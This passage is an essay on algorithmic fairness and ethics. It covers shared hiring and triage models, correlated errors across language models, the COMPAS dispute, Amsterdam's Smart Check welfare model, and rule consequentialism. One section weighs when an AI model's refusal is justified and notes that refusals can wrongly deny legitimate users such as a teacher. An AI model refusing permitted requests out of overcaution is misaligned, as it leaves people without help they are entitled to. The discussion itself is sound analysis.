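| People wrongly rejected by all ten | almost certainly none | 10,000 |

The error rate is the same in both columns, so an audit of any one employer would find no difference. Under the shared model, most people avoid wrongful rejection entirely, but 10,000 have nowhere else to apply.

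Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argued in 2022 that the main moral problem with arbitrary algorithms is that they repeat the same rule across many decisions. In their view, a manager who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is being silly but does not wrong the people turned away, who can apply elsewhere. When one algorithm replaces thousands of managers, the same arbitrary preference can exclude a person from a large part of the job market. They therefore recommend making decisions less uniform, for example by adding some randomness, more than making each one less arbitrary.

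*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) retells the case of Kyle Behm, whom employers repeatedly rejected. He eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently picked up on his mental health condition. The article also sets out Creel's later contractualist argument that people whom a shared system excludes everywhere could reasonably reject it if a feasible, cheap alternative would reduce such exclusion. An alternative that merely excludes different people would not be enough.

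*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) provides the first data on what happened to the same applicants at several employers. The data come from pymetrics, a company whose models screen job applicants. The paper found 42 models that screened for more than one company, so rejection by one company meant rejection by any other that used the same model. The pattern of rejections also differed from what independent decisions would produce. In a simulation in which everyone applied everywhere, every applicant got a recommendation from at least one pymetrics model. With more realistic behaviour, some people still received only rejections, so applying more widely is mostly a theoretical remedy.

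#### Why a more accurate model can do worse

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that employers who share a model can make worse hires overall, even if the model is more accurate than their own judgement and nothing unexpected goes wrong. If two firms use the same ranking, the firm that chooses second gets the next candidate on it. If they judge separately, the second firm assesses everyone who is left for itself, and may find a good candidate whom the first firm underrated.

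In triage, too, a comparison of single visits can overstate the benefit of software that every hospital shares. Suppose nurses miss a dangerous condition in 10% of the patients who have it, and software misses it in 5%. If every patient sent home goes to a second hospital, where another nurse assesses them independently, the nurses miss only 1% of patients twice. If both hospitals use the software and patients give the same answers, it still misses 5%. The true gap would be smaller, because real patients do not all seek a second opinion, their symptoms change, and nurses with similar training make similar mistakes.

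*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates how much total welfare a hiring market could lose when firms rely on the same algorithmic advice, and concludes that the risk does not seem grave in markets that fit its model. In hiring, a job that one applicant misses out on usually goes to another. This conclusion doesn't carry over to medicine, because sending home a patient with a heart attack does not save another patient's life.

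### Do different models make different mistakes?

Employers or hospitals could reduce shared errors by buying systems from different companies, but only if those systems fail on different people. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposed that systems built from the same components, such as training data or an underlying model, are more likely to give the same person the same result. Systems from different companies may therefore vary less than they seem to.

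*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest test so far, compared more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. On another set, the figures were 42% and about 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. If that trend continues, better models will make fewer mistakes, but using several of them together will offer less protection against the mistakes that remain.

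Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market using real CVs and job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If 20 firms chose independently at random, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75^20) would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. Some of those people may have been unsuited to the job, so the 20% figure is not a rate of wrongful exclusion.

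A second simulation, in which each firm could hire only one person, had more mixed results. Applicants who found jobs got ones they liked better when all the firms used a single model, because the favoured candidates could choose from several offers. Firms hired the best candidates when they used the latest models, even though those models shared more errors than randomly chosen ones. But applying to more firms helped much less when they all used a single model. Someone who applied to 30 firms was only about twice as likely to find a job as someone who applied to one, compared with seven times as likely when firms chose independently at random.

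Results from 2026 vary with the task and the models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research, not from people answering the same questions. Some of the correlation also comes from forecasting itself, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which used 62 tasks, errors correlated at 0.90 within a cluster of weaker models but at only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, the two best performers. This runs against the trend Kim and colleagues found and suggests that buyers should test the particular models they plan to combine.

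#### Why comparing pairs is not enough

Even a low correlation between every pair of models doesn't show how often all of them fail together. Imagine three triage systems that each misjudge half of a set of difficult patients, where any two of them both fail on a quarter of the patients. Each pair then looks perfectly independent. Yet this is compatible with two very different patterns:

- On a quarter of the patients all three systems are right, and on the rest exactly two are wrong. They never all fail together.
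- On a quarter of the patients all three systems are wrong, and on the rest exactly one is wrong.

If a hospital used all three systems and sent a patient to a doctor whenever any of them raised an alarm, it would miss none of these patients under the first pattern and a quarter of them under the second.

Chen (2026) proves the general point in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* and measures joint failure directly. All 67 models tested, from 21 providers, failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted only about 2%. No method of voting or choosing among the models' answers could therefore exceed 94.8% accuracy on those 330 problems. The 5.2% estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.0% to 8.1%, and a mistake in the answer key would look like a failure by every model. All the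 models failed together on 12.7% of graduate-level science questions without multiple-choice options.

These tests used exam questions, forecasts and CVs, so they don't measure how often two triage systems would miss the same patient. They do show that a hospital shouldn't multiply the two systems' error rates to get the chance that both fail. It has to run both systems on the same patients and count the cases that both get wrong.

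### Answering everyone who might send a message

Anthropic builds the policy view into the instructions for its Claude models. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the model's decisions about how to respond as "more like policies than individual choices". It suggests imagining that 1,000 different users have sent the same message and looking for the best response to all of them.

One of Anthropic's examples is a question about which common household chemicals make a dangerous gas when mixed. If 1,000 people asked it, a few might want to hurt someone, but most would probably be curious or want to avoid an accident, and the information is easy to find. Anthropic therefore thinks it is probably fine for Claude to answer. It wants Claude to be more hesitant to give detailed instructions for making such gases at home, because a user who requests them is more clearly asking for something harmful.

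Whether to refuse a request depends on the possible harm and the benefit to other users, as well as on how many people mean harm. Anthropic says that some tasks are dangerous enough to refuse even if only one user in 1,000, or one in a million, could use them to harm others, while other tasks are fine even if most people who ask mean harm, because the possible damage is small or the remaining users benefit a lot. In terms of aggregate benefit, if one user in 1,000 would misuse an answer, refusing everyone is better only if the harm from that person outweighs the benefit to the other 999. Only harm that the refusal would prevent counts, so it matters whether the information is available elsewhere. Anthropic adds that an unhelpful reply is never automatically safe, so a refusal has to meet the same test as an answer.

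This is the designer's viewpoint in Thoma's sense, and it has the drawback she describes. A chemistry teacher with a good reason for asking may get the same refusal as someone planning an attack, because the model usually cannot verify which one is writing. This approach also relies on an estimate of who sends each message. If that estimate is wrong, the model can give the wrong reply to everyone who asks, whereas a pharmacist who misjudges one customer makes one mistake.

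## Fairness when errors fall unevenly

Software that applies one rule to everyone can still make most of its mistakes about one group. Members of that group may then have a comparative complaint, that the system treats them worse than it treats other people, and a baseline complaint, that it leaves them worse off than they would be without it. The philosopher Joel Feinberg similarly distinguished cases where what a person is due depends on how others fare from cases where it does not, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* applies his distinction to software.

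In the concentrated version of the triage example, patients with the rare condition have both complaints. Their risk of death with the system is 6 in 10,000, which is higher than the 2.8 that ordinary patients face and the 4 they would face under the nurses. But people can have one complaint without the other. If the system had left deaths in the rare-condition group at 20, those patients would have only the comparative complaint. Suppose instead that the nurses had been especially good with pregnant women, whose risk was 1 in 10,000, and the system doubled it to 2. These women would have only the baseline complaint, because they would still be safer than everyone else.

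Withholding a system always removes the complaint that it makes a group worse off than they would be without it. It removes the complaint that one group is treated worse than another only if the people who do the work instead treat the groups equally, and they may not.

### The COMPAS dispute

Most research on fairness in machine learning concerns the comparative complaint, and much of it goes back to a 2016 argument about a tool called COMPAS. The company Northpointe developed it to predict whether a defendant would reoffend, and officials in many US states have used it when deciding bail, sentencing and parole. It gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10 based on answers to questions, none of them about race.

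ProPublica journalists checked the risk scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, against whether they reoffended over the next two years. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) summarises their findings. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. Among those who reoffended, Black defendants were about half as likely as white ones to have been rated low-risk. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black people.

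Northpointe replied that a high-risk rating meant the same thing for both races, because similar shares of the Black and white defendants with that rating went on to reoffend. The two sides did not disagree about the data. They were using different criteria of fairness, both of which Chouldechova defines:

- Predictive parity holds if, among the people a tool rates as high risk, the same share of each group reoffends.
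- Error rate balance holds if each group has the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate.

The false positive rate is the share of people who do not reoffend whom the tool rates as high risk. The false negative rate is the share of people who do reoffend whom it rates as low risk. Predictive parity concerns how likely a defendant with a given rating is to reoffend, which is what a judge wants to know. A defendant who does not intend to reoffend wants to know how likely the tool is to rate them as high risk anyway, and the false positive rate measures this.

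### Why the two criteria conflict

Chouldechova showed that a tool generally cannot meet both criteria if one group reoffends more often than the other. Her proof is one equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- p is the base rate, the share of the group that reoffends.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people with a high-risk rating who reoffend.
- FNR is the false negative rate.
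- FPR is the false positive rate.

The equation follows from counting people. In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool correctly rates pN × (1 − FNR) of them as high risk. There are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong high-risk ratings for every correct one, so multiplying the number of correct ones by that fraction gives the number of false positives. Dividing by (1 − p)N, the number of people who do not reoffend, gives the false positive rate.

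Suppose a tool predicts reoffending in two groups of 1,000 people. In each group, 70% of the people it flags reoffend, and it misses 30% of those who reoffend. Half of group A reoffends, but only 30% of group B does.

| | Group A (p = 0.5) | Group B (p = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend, high-risk rating | 350 | 210 |
| Reoffend, low-risk rating | 150 | 90 |
| Do not reoffend, high-risk rating | 150 | 90 |
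| Do not reoffend, low-risk rating | 350 | 610 |
| Positive predictive value | 70% | 70% |
| False negative rate | 30% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 30% | about 13% |

Group A has the higher false positive rate for two reasons. The tool rates more people in group A as high-risk, so it wrongly flags more of them (150, compared with 90 in group B). Group A also has fewer people who do not reoffend (500, compared with 700), and the false positive rate is the share of those people who are wrongly flagged.

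A more accurate tool would narrow the gap. With a PPV of 0.9 and an FNR of 0.1, the false positive rates would be 10% for group A and about 4% for group B. But group A's rate would still be 2.3 times group B's, because p/(1 − p) is the only part of the equation that differs between them. The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal, or if the tool never gives a high-risk rating to anyone who does not reoffend.

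In the Broward County data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Because these rates differed and COMPAS roughly satisfied predictive parity, its error rates could not all match across the two groups. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result at about the same time for the average scores each group receives.

#### The price of equal error rates

A court that insisted on equal false positive rates would have to give up something else. To bring group A's rate down to 13% with the same PPV, the tool would have to miss 70% of the people in group A who reoffend, instead of 30%. Chouldechova finds similarly that if COMPAS had the same false positive rate and PPV for Black and white defendants, the false negative rate for Black defendants would rise to around 70%.

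She thinks it may sometimes be better to give up predictive parity, for example by using different cut-off scores for the two groups. A judge who saw a high-risk rating would then need to know the defendant's race to interpret it, which many people would also consider unfair.

### What the result does not show

The equation did not require COMPAS to be as unequal as it was. With the same PPV and FNR for both races, the difference in base rates would have made the false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times the white rate. Chouldechova's regression results imply rates of about 45% and 23%, a ratio of 1.9. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants had 1.7 times the odds of a high-risk rating that white defendants had, even after she adjusted for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge.

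The base rates may also be wrong, because they count only people who got caught. Chouldechova cites FBI figures in which the police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If the police catch one group's offenders more often, that group will seem to reoffend more even if it does not. A tool can then satisfy predictive parity in the recorded data while overstating that group's risk.

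The effect of a false positive depends on how officials use the score. If a high-risk rating adds 12 months to a sentence, people in group A who would not have reoffended serve about two months more on average than their counterparts in group B. If the rating leads to an offer of drug treatment or job training, the same gap in false positive rates might favour group A.

The harms differ in triage, where a false positive means that a doctor sees a healthy patient early, while a false negative can kill someone. A hospital therefore has good reason to care most about equal false negative rates, and it can combine these with predictive parity if it lets false positive rates differ. Ben Green and Lily Hu argue that treating the conflict between criteria as proof that fairness is impossible is "mistaking the map for the territory", a remark quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia.

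### Hedden's coins

The philosopher Brian Hedden argues that fairness does not require most of these criteria. He considered eleven and rejected all but calibration within groups, which requires that, among people with a given risk score, the share who reoffend matches the score in every group. Among defendants with a score of 30%, for example, 30% of the Black defendants and 30% of the white defendants would reoffend. Otherwise, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his view, the same score would be different evidence depending on a person's group.

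His main example involves coins. In a version with simpler numbers, two rooms each contain 100 people, and each person has a coin printed with its true chance of landing heads. In Room A, half the coins have an 80% chance and half a 20% chance. In Room B, half have a 60% chance and half a 40% chance. A program reports the printed number as its score and predicts heads whenever the number is above 50%.

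The program uses the best possible evidence about each coin and ignores the rooms, so it is hard to see how it could be unfair to anyone. But among the coins that land tails, it will on average have predicted heads for 20% in Room A and 40% in Room B, so it fails error rate balance. Its predictions of heads come true 80% of the time in Room A and 60% in Room B, so it also fails predictive parity. It fails both criteria even though half the coins in each room land heads, but it passes calibration.

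Hedden's example is convincing against the claim that unequal error rates are always unfair. It does not show that they are fair in a real system, where a patient's true risk is unknown. In the example, the error rates differ because the coins in Room B are harder to predict. With the rare condition, the software makes errors because it is missing a question, and nurses do better with those patients. Seth Lazar and Jake Stone have a criterion that fits this case. They argue that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it without unreasonably worsening its predictions for others.

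A bad system can also easily satisfy calibration. If software gave every patient with the rare condition the same score, equal to the group's average risk, the score would be calibrated for them but useless for finding the ones who were dying. Hu further objects that a tool calibrated for Black and white defendants, or for men and women, will not be calibrated for every group to which a person belongs unless it is perfectly accurate. She concludes that a given score does not really mean the same thing for every group.

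Unequal error rates are best treated as a reason to investigate, because they can come from careless design or poor data, but also from real differences between groups that the developer did not create.

### Levelling down

When people complain that they are worse off than others, a developer can always remove the complaint by making the others worse off. Philosophers call this levelling down, and it is the basis of an objection to valuing equality for its own sake. Derek Parfit pointed out that if inequality is bad in itself, a disaster that brings the better-off down to everyone else's level is an improvement in one respect, although it helps nobody.

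Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that standard methods for making software fair often equalize groups by making the better-off group worse off. In their example, a system that predicts lung cancer misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. Its developers could instead reclassify the Black patients with the least certain predictions as high risk. This would catch more cancers but also lead to more unnecessary scans, and at some point there would be too many false alarms to accept.

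If a gap remains, the developers can close it by reclassifying some white patients as low risk. Suppose the system now catches 80% of future cancers among Black patients and 90% among white patients. Lowering the detection rate for white patients to 80% would mean missing 100 more cases for every 1,000 white patients who will develop cancer. The system would then satisfy a common definition of fairness without helping any Black patients.

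This can happen without any developer intending it. Developers usually instruct the software to make the groups equal on some measure and otherwise stay as accurate as possible. Changing low-confidence predictions reduces accuracy least, and both groups have some. Raising the worse-off group a little and lowering the other a little therefore preserves more accuracy than raising the worse-off group all the way, which would require changing predictions made with fairly high confidence.

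Mittelstadt and colleagues ran examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and found that each improved results for the disadvantaged group but worsened them for the other. They also cite Zietlow and colleagues, who found that most fairness methods for image-analysis software increased equality by lowering the average detection rate for every group.

The toolkit examples used data on income and credit, where one group's loss can make another's gain possible. If a bank can make only 100 loans, giving more to women means giving fewer to men. Mittelstadt and colleagues criticise only losses that do nothing to produce the other group's gains. Losses in medical diagnosis are usually of this kind, because finding one patient's tumour does not require missing another's. The researchers recommend setting a minimum standard for every group, such as a lowest acceptable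 detection rate, instead of a maximum gap between groups.

#### Is withholding the triage system levelling down?

In the concentrated version, withholding the system leaves ordinary patients worse off and raises total deaths. But about ten fewer patients with the rare condition die each year, so withholding it is not levelling down.

Suppose again that the system leaves deaths among patients with the rare condition at 20. Withholding it would then be levelling down, because it would make the two groups' risks equal by letting 110 more ordinary patients die, without saving anyone with the rare condition.

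Patients with the rare condition have the baseline complaint in the first case but not in the second. A regulator who looked only at the gap between the groups might still treat the two cases alike.

### Equality, priority and maximin

Three principles that focus on how benefits are distributed conflict in these cases. Strict equality requires minimising the gap between groups. Maximin, associated with the American philosopher John Rawls, requires the option under which the worst-off group does best. Prioritarianism adds up benefits, but gives each one more weight the worse off its recipient is.

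| Principle, applied to groups' risks | Rare-condition deaths rise to 30 | Rare-condition deaths stay at 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict equality | Withhold | Withhold |
| Maximin | Withhold | No preference |
| Priority to the worse-off | Release, unless their lives count at least 11 times as much | Release |

Strict equality favours withholding in both cases, which is hard to defend in the second. Most egalitarians avoid this conclusion by treating equality as one value among several, so they can say that withholding would be better in one respect but much worse overall.

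Maximin favours withholding in the first case because the worst-off group's risk is 6 in 10,000 with the system and 4 without it. In the second case the worst-off group's risk is 4 either way, so maximin ranks the two options equally. A common extension breaks the tie in favour of release by comparing risks for the next worst-off group. But maximin, like the strict ex ante view of complaints about risk, ignores the size of each group. Rawls proposed his principle for the basic institutions of a society, not for a hospital's choice of software.

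A prioritarian has to choose how much extra weight to give the worse-off group. In the first case, release is better unless each of the 10 lives lost in that group counts at least 11 times as much as one of the 110 saved. A weight that large would be hard to justify for a difference in risk of about 3 in 10,000. In the second case nobody loses, so no weight would make withholding better.

All these answers depend on judging how well off each group is by its risk. If we judge by outcomes instead, the worst-off people are those who die, whichever group they belong to. A prioritarian would then give the same weight to two patients who die at the same age, and would prefer 300 deaths to 400. Under maximin, the two options would be equally good, because somebody dies either way. In the scattered version, where everyone's risk falls equally, equality gives no reason to choose either option, and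 the other two principles support release.

Prioritarianism seems to handle the two cases best. It gives serious weight to the extra risk to patients with the rare condition, but a large enough gain to others can still outweigh a small group's loss. It also gives no support to levelling down, because it does not compare people with one another.

### Are some fairness measures Kantian?

Mougan and Brand (2023), in *Kantian Deontology Meets AI Alignment*, connect fairness measures to moral theories in another way. They argue that measures based on error rates are utilitarian because they look at outcomes, while measures of how a model behaves are closer to Kant. They place three measures on the Kantian side:

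- Demographic parity requires a model to give the same share of each group a positive result.
- Equal treatment requires the explanations for the model's decisions to be independent of group.
- Individual fairness requires similar people to get similar results.

Wachter and colleagues survey 14 group fairness measures, find that 12 rely on errors, and conclude that the field depends too heavily on utilitarianism.

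The label "utilitarian" does not fit equal error rates, because a utilitarian would accept unequal rates if the overall outcome were better. Insisting on equal rates may mean accepting a worse one, as levelling down shows. A Kantian also has at least as much reason as a utilitarian to care about the innocent people who face suspicion because of false positives.

Demographic parity is not clearly Kantian either. In the worked example, the tool rates 50% of group A and 30% of group B as high-risk. Suppose a court required 40% for both. The tool would then rate 400 of the 1,000 people in group B as high-risk. Only 300 people in the group will reoffend, so at least 100 of those 400 will not, even if the tool is perfect. If a high-risk rating means jail, the court would be jailing those people to make two percentages match, which looks like using them merely as a means.

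Mougan and Brand object that judging people by their group ignores their individual worth, but one of the measures they recommend, demographic parity, is itself a statistic about groups. They recommend it even though they quote a warning by Ruggieri and colleagues that pursuing "independence", another name for demographic parity, can leave some subgroups worse off.

Individual fairness is closer to what they want. It requires that the difference between two people's results be no larger than a constant times the difference between the people. But somebody has to decide which differences count. If two patients have identical symptoms but only one has the rare condition, they are similar when compared by symptoms and very different when compared by condition. Anscombe asked which description of an act to test, and the parallel question here is which description of a person to use.

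Their suggestion about procedure is more promising. A Kantian would want to know whether people understand how officials judge them, can challenge the result, and are treated as individuals who answer for their own conduct. Error rates can't establish any of this. Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare-fraud model drew objections about both its error rates and whether the city should judge people this way at all.

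### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can send it to investigators. The investigators may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to city figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint report by several news organisations.

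In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would take over the first screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people and find a higher proportion of faulty applications. Officials had reason to be careful, because in a national scandal Dutch authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly with the help of an algorithm.

#### How the city built and corrected it

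The developers used a model whose predictions are relatively easy to explain and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. It scored applicants on 15 characteristics, such as their assets, previous benefits and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes.

These records reflected earlier caseworkers' judgements, including any prejudices. They were also unrepresentative. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* found that over half the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

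Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model and error figures from the city. The original model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants differed on every measure, but not always in the same direction:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not warrant investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
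| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures but harder on Dutch applicants by the last, because the Dutch applicants it flagged were more likely to have done nothing wrong. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch applicants in the data warranted investigation. Because these base rates differed, the measures were bound to conflict, as they did in the COMPAS dispute. The city admitted that deciding who "warranted investigation" was partly subjective, so the base rates may have been biased.

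The city chose to equalise the second measure, which Lighthouse calls the false positive share, to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly across groups. An honest applicant would most want to know their own chance of being flagged, which could still differ by group. If the model had wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants in each group, an applicant who did not warrant investigation would have had about a 37% chance of being flagged if non-Dutch, and 28% if Dutch.

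By the city's measure, the first model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. To correct this, the team reweighted the training data, giving more weight to Western applicants whose applications had warranted investigation and to non-Western applicants whose applications had not, and less weight to the rest. This nearly closed the gap, but the gap in the last measure grew. So did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants, which nobody had tried to correct.

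Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that a model that treats migrants fairly overall might still treat migrant women unfairly, or migrant women in certain postcodes. He also objected to predicting a person's conduct from data on past behaviour, even if the errors fell evenly across groups. In March 2022, a council of benefit recipients and their advocates had asked the city to stop, arguing that using so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

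#### What the pilot found

The city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. According to Lighthouse Reports, the bias reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also sent more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at picking out applications that needed investigating.

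Lighthouse attributes the extra investigations to a cut-off score that was too low, which the city could easily have raised. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, though it may partly have been chance. Suppose half of 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of all applicants. A 22% difference would mean it wrongly flagged about 88 women and 72 men, and a gap at least that large would occur about one time in five even if the model treated the sexes alike. If it wrongly flagged 30%, the same 22% difference would be unlikely to arise by chance.

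The city's final evaluation, as summarised on the research platform openresearch.amsterdam, was more favourable. It found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The sources also disagree about how the pilot worked. Lighthouse states that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so nobody could compare the two directly, while the news report describes a person reviewing the same applications. If Lighthouse is right, the city had to compare the model with caseworkers' results on other applications, which would make either side's claim about performance less certain.

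#### Why the city dropped it

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for welfare, stopped the project because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. De Zwart had just recommended stopping it because the model might automate unequal treatment and the city had not shown that it was useful enough to justify the risk. The city council confirmed the decision the following April. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, would have preferred to test for about another year.

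De Zwart's second reason, the lack of a clear benefit, is better than the first. The first requires certainty that a system does not discriminate, a standard no human process could meet either. If a model has no clear benefit, the city does not need to decide how much unfairness a benefit would excuse.

If the journalists are right, more people were investigated because of the model, with little benefit. Dropping it then removed the complaint that it left people worse off than they would have been without it, as well as the complaint that it treated some groups worse than others. If the city's evaluation is right, the model wrongly flagged fewer honest applicants, so dropping it would have exposed some of them to needless investigations. And if the model had wrongly flagged fewer people in every group, dropping it because the remaining errors were uneven would have been levelling down, which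 means making some people worse off for the sake of equality without making anyone better off.

#### Was the human process fairer?

Unusually, the city had also tested its caseworkers for bias. It found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and Dutch nationals than non-Dutch ones. The model treated the same groups worse in the pilot, so the city gave it up partly because of a kind of bias its staff had already shown. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, told the reporters that stopping was itself a decision to return to a biased process.

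Before the pilot, the city was confident that the model was fairer than the existing process. Its *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register states that the model treated groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics. The pilot undermined that claim, but there is no good evidence that the caseworkers were fairer than the model, or of how unfair either was.

People have some advantages that these error figures leave out, such as being able to ask an applicant about a strange bank transfer before involving an investigator. But Smart Check kept people in the process. According to the Algorithm Register, a member of staff had to check each flagged application before a full investigation, and another made the final decision about benefits.

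In a 2024 draft letter to councillors, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, the city of Amsterdam conceded that it could not prevent bias among its staff, because everyone has some. A second person checks each decision, and employees can take training. The city also planned to add random checks alongside those prompted by suspicion, to find out whether bias affected whom its staff investigated.

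Random checks could show how often each group's applications contain mistakes. Neither the caseworkers nor the model could work this out, because past investigations contain little information about people whom nobody suspected. Random checks would also give every applicant the same chance of being checked, though some honest people would still face a check. Until 2007, Amsterdam achieved the same equality much more intrusively, by visiting every applicant at home.

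## Fixed rules or case-by-case weighing

Amsterdam used to visit every welfare applicant, a fixed rule that left no room for prejudice but sent inspectors to many honest people's homes. Regulators and developers of AI systems can likewise follow a rule set in advance, such as never releasing a triage system that raises the risk for any identifiable group, or they can weigh each system's benefits and harms.

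That rule will sometimes give the wrong answer. For example, it would withhold a system that saved 110 lives a year but slightly endangered 50 patients. Many consequentialists favour rules despite such results, because people who weigh each case make mistakes too.

### Why weighing goes wrong

A developer usually judges its own product after spending years and a good deal of money on it, and it can judge too favourably without being dishonest. Suppose it builds ten versions of a triage system, tests each one, and releases the one that misses the fewest conditions. Luck probably contributed to that result, so the test score will overstate how well the system does in hospitals.

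Competition makes the problem worse. Suppose five developers each finish a system that does more harm than good, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that its system is beneficial. If their judgements are independent, the chance that at least one releases its system is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. The most optimistic developer decides for everyone, and its optimism is often mistaken. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse.

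Suppose developers have built 100 medical systems. Half would each save 100 lives a year, and the other half would each cause 100 extra deaths a year. Developers who trust their own tests release most of the helpful systems and many of the harmful ones. A rule that also requires an independent trial stops more of both, and it does better if the additional systems it stops are mostly harmful.

| Who decides | Helpful systems released | Harmful systems released | Net lives saved a year |
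|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, case by case | 45 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 2,500 |
| Developers, plus an independent trial | 35 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 3,300 |

The rule saves 800 more lives a year than case-by-case judgement, although it blocks ten helpful systems that developers would have released. If developers were better judges and released fewer than 12 of the harmful systems, case-by-case judgement would save more lives.

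The table also leaves out the time a trial takes. If each trial lasts a year, the rule saves nobody in that year and needs a little over four years to catch up, assuming the harmful systems stay in use. If hospitals noticed the extra deaths and withdrew those systems after a year, releasing everything the developers approved would save more lives than the rule. A strict rule is therefore most useful where harm is hard to notice, as with chatbots and suicide, and less useful where somebody counts the failures and acts on them.

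Rules also let outsiders check what a developer has done. A hospital can find out whether a developer ran an independent trial, but it can't easily tell whether the developer weighed lives honestly. Patients who know the limits in advance may be more willing to accept a system that sometimes fails. A developer also knows which tests it has to pass, but it may then build the system to pass those tests and neglect whatever they leave out.

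### Hooker's code

Rule consequentialism turns this practical advice into a theory of right and wrong. The philosopher Brad Hooker gave its best-known recent version in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000). On his view, an act is wrong if it breaks the code of rules that would have the best expected results if nearly everyone in each new generation came to accept it. He measures results by well-being, with some priority for the worst off.

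Hooker says "nearly everyone" because a code that assumed perfect compliance would need no rules for dealing with people who ignore it. He also takes into account how hard the code would be to teach. A rule with forty exceptions might lead to better decisions than a simple one, but people would take longer to learn it, apply it less reliably, and find it easier to invent another exception for themselves.

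A rule that AI developers should release anything they believe does more good than harm would probably do badly on this test, because of how companies would use it. A better rule might require developers to measure failures by group, publish the results, and, where hospitals can identify the members in time, exclude any group that the system makes less safe. In the version of the triage example where failures are concentrated, that rule would also save more lives than releasing the system to everyone.

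#### Rule worship

The Australian philosopher J. J. C. Smart thought rule consequentialism was irrational. Suppose a rule usually has the best results, but a developer knows that breaking it this once would save more lives. If the rule's only purpose was to save lives, Smart saw no reason to follow it in such a case, and he called doing so "rule worship". He accepted rules of thumb, which save time and guard against bias, but thought people should drop them when they clearly give the wrong answer.

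Someone could answer Smart by adding an exception to the rule for every case where breaking it does more good, but the rule would then recommend the same acts as case-by-case weighing. Lyons makes a similar argument about describing an act completely.

One reply is that a developer's confidence that its system deserves an exception is poor evidence that it does. In the table, the independent trial blocks 28 systems that developers wanted to release. Each developer thinks its system deserves an exception, but only 10 of the 28 are helpful. Granting all the exceptions would save 1,000 lives a year but cause 1,800 deaths a year.

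That reply is correct, but Smart could accept it. Developers should usually obey the rule because they will usually be wrong when they want to break it, yet this does not show that breaking it is wrong when the evidence really is good.

Hooker himself replies that his theory is justified because it fits our considered moral beliefs better than rival theories do and explains them by a single principle, not because we have a duty to produce the best outcome. Someone who accepts the theory on those grounds can consistently keep a rule when breaking it would do more good. But the theory then loses some of its appeal to people who were consequentialists because they thought only outcomes mattered.

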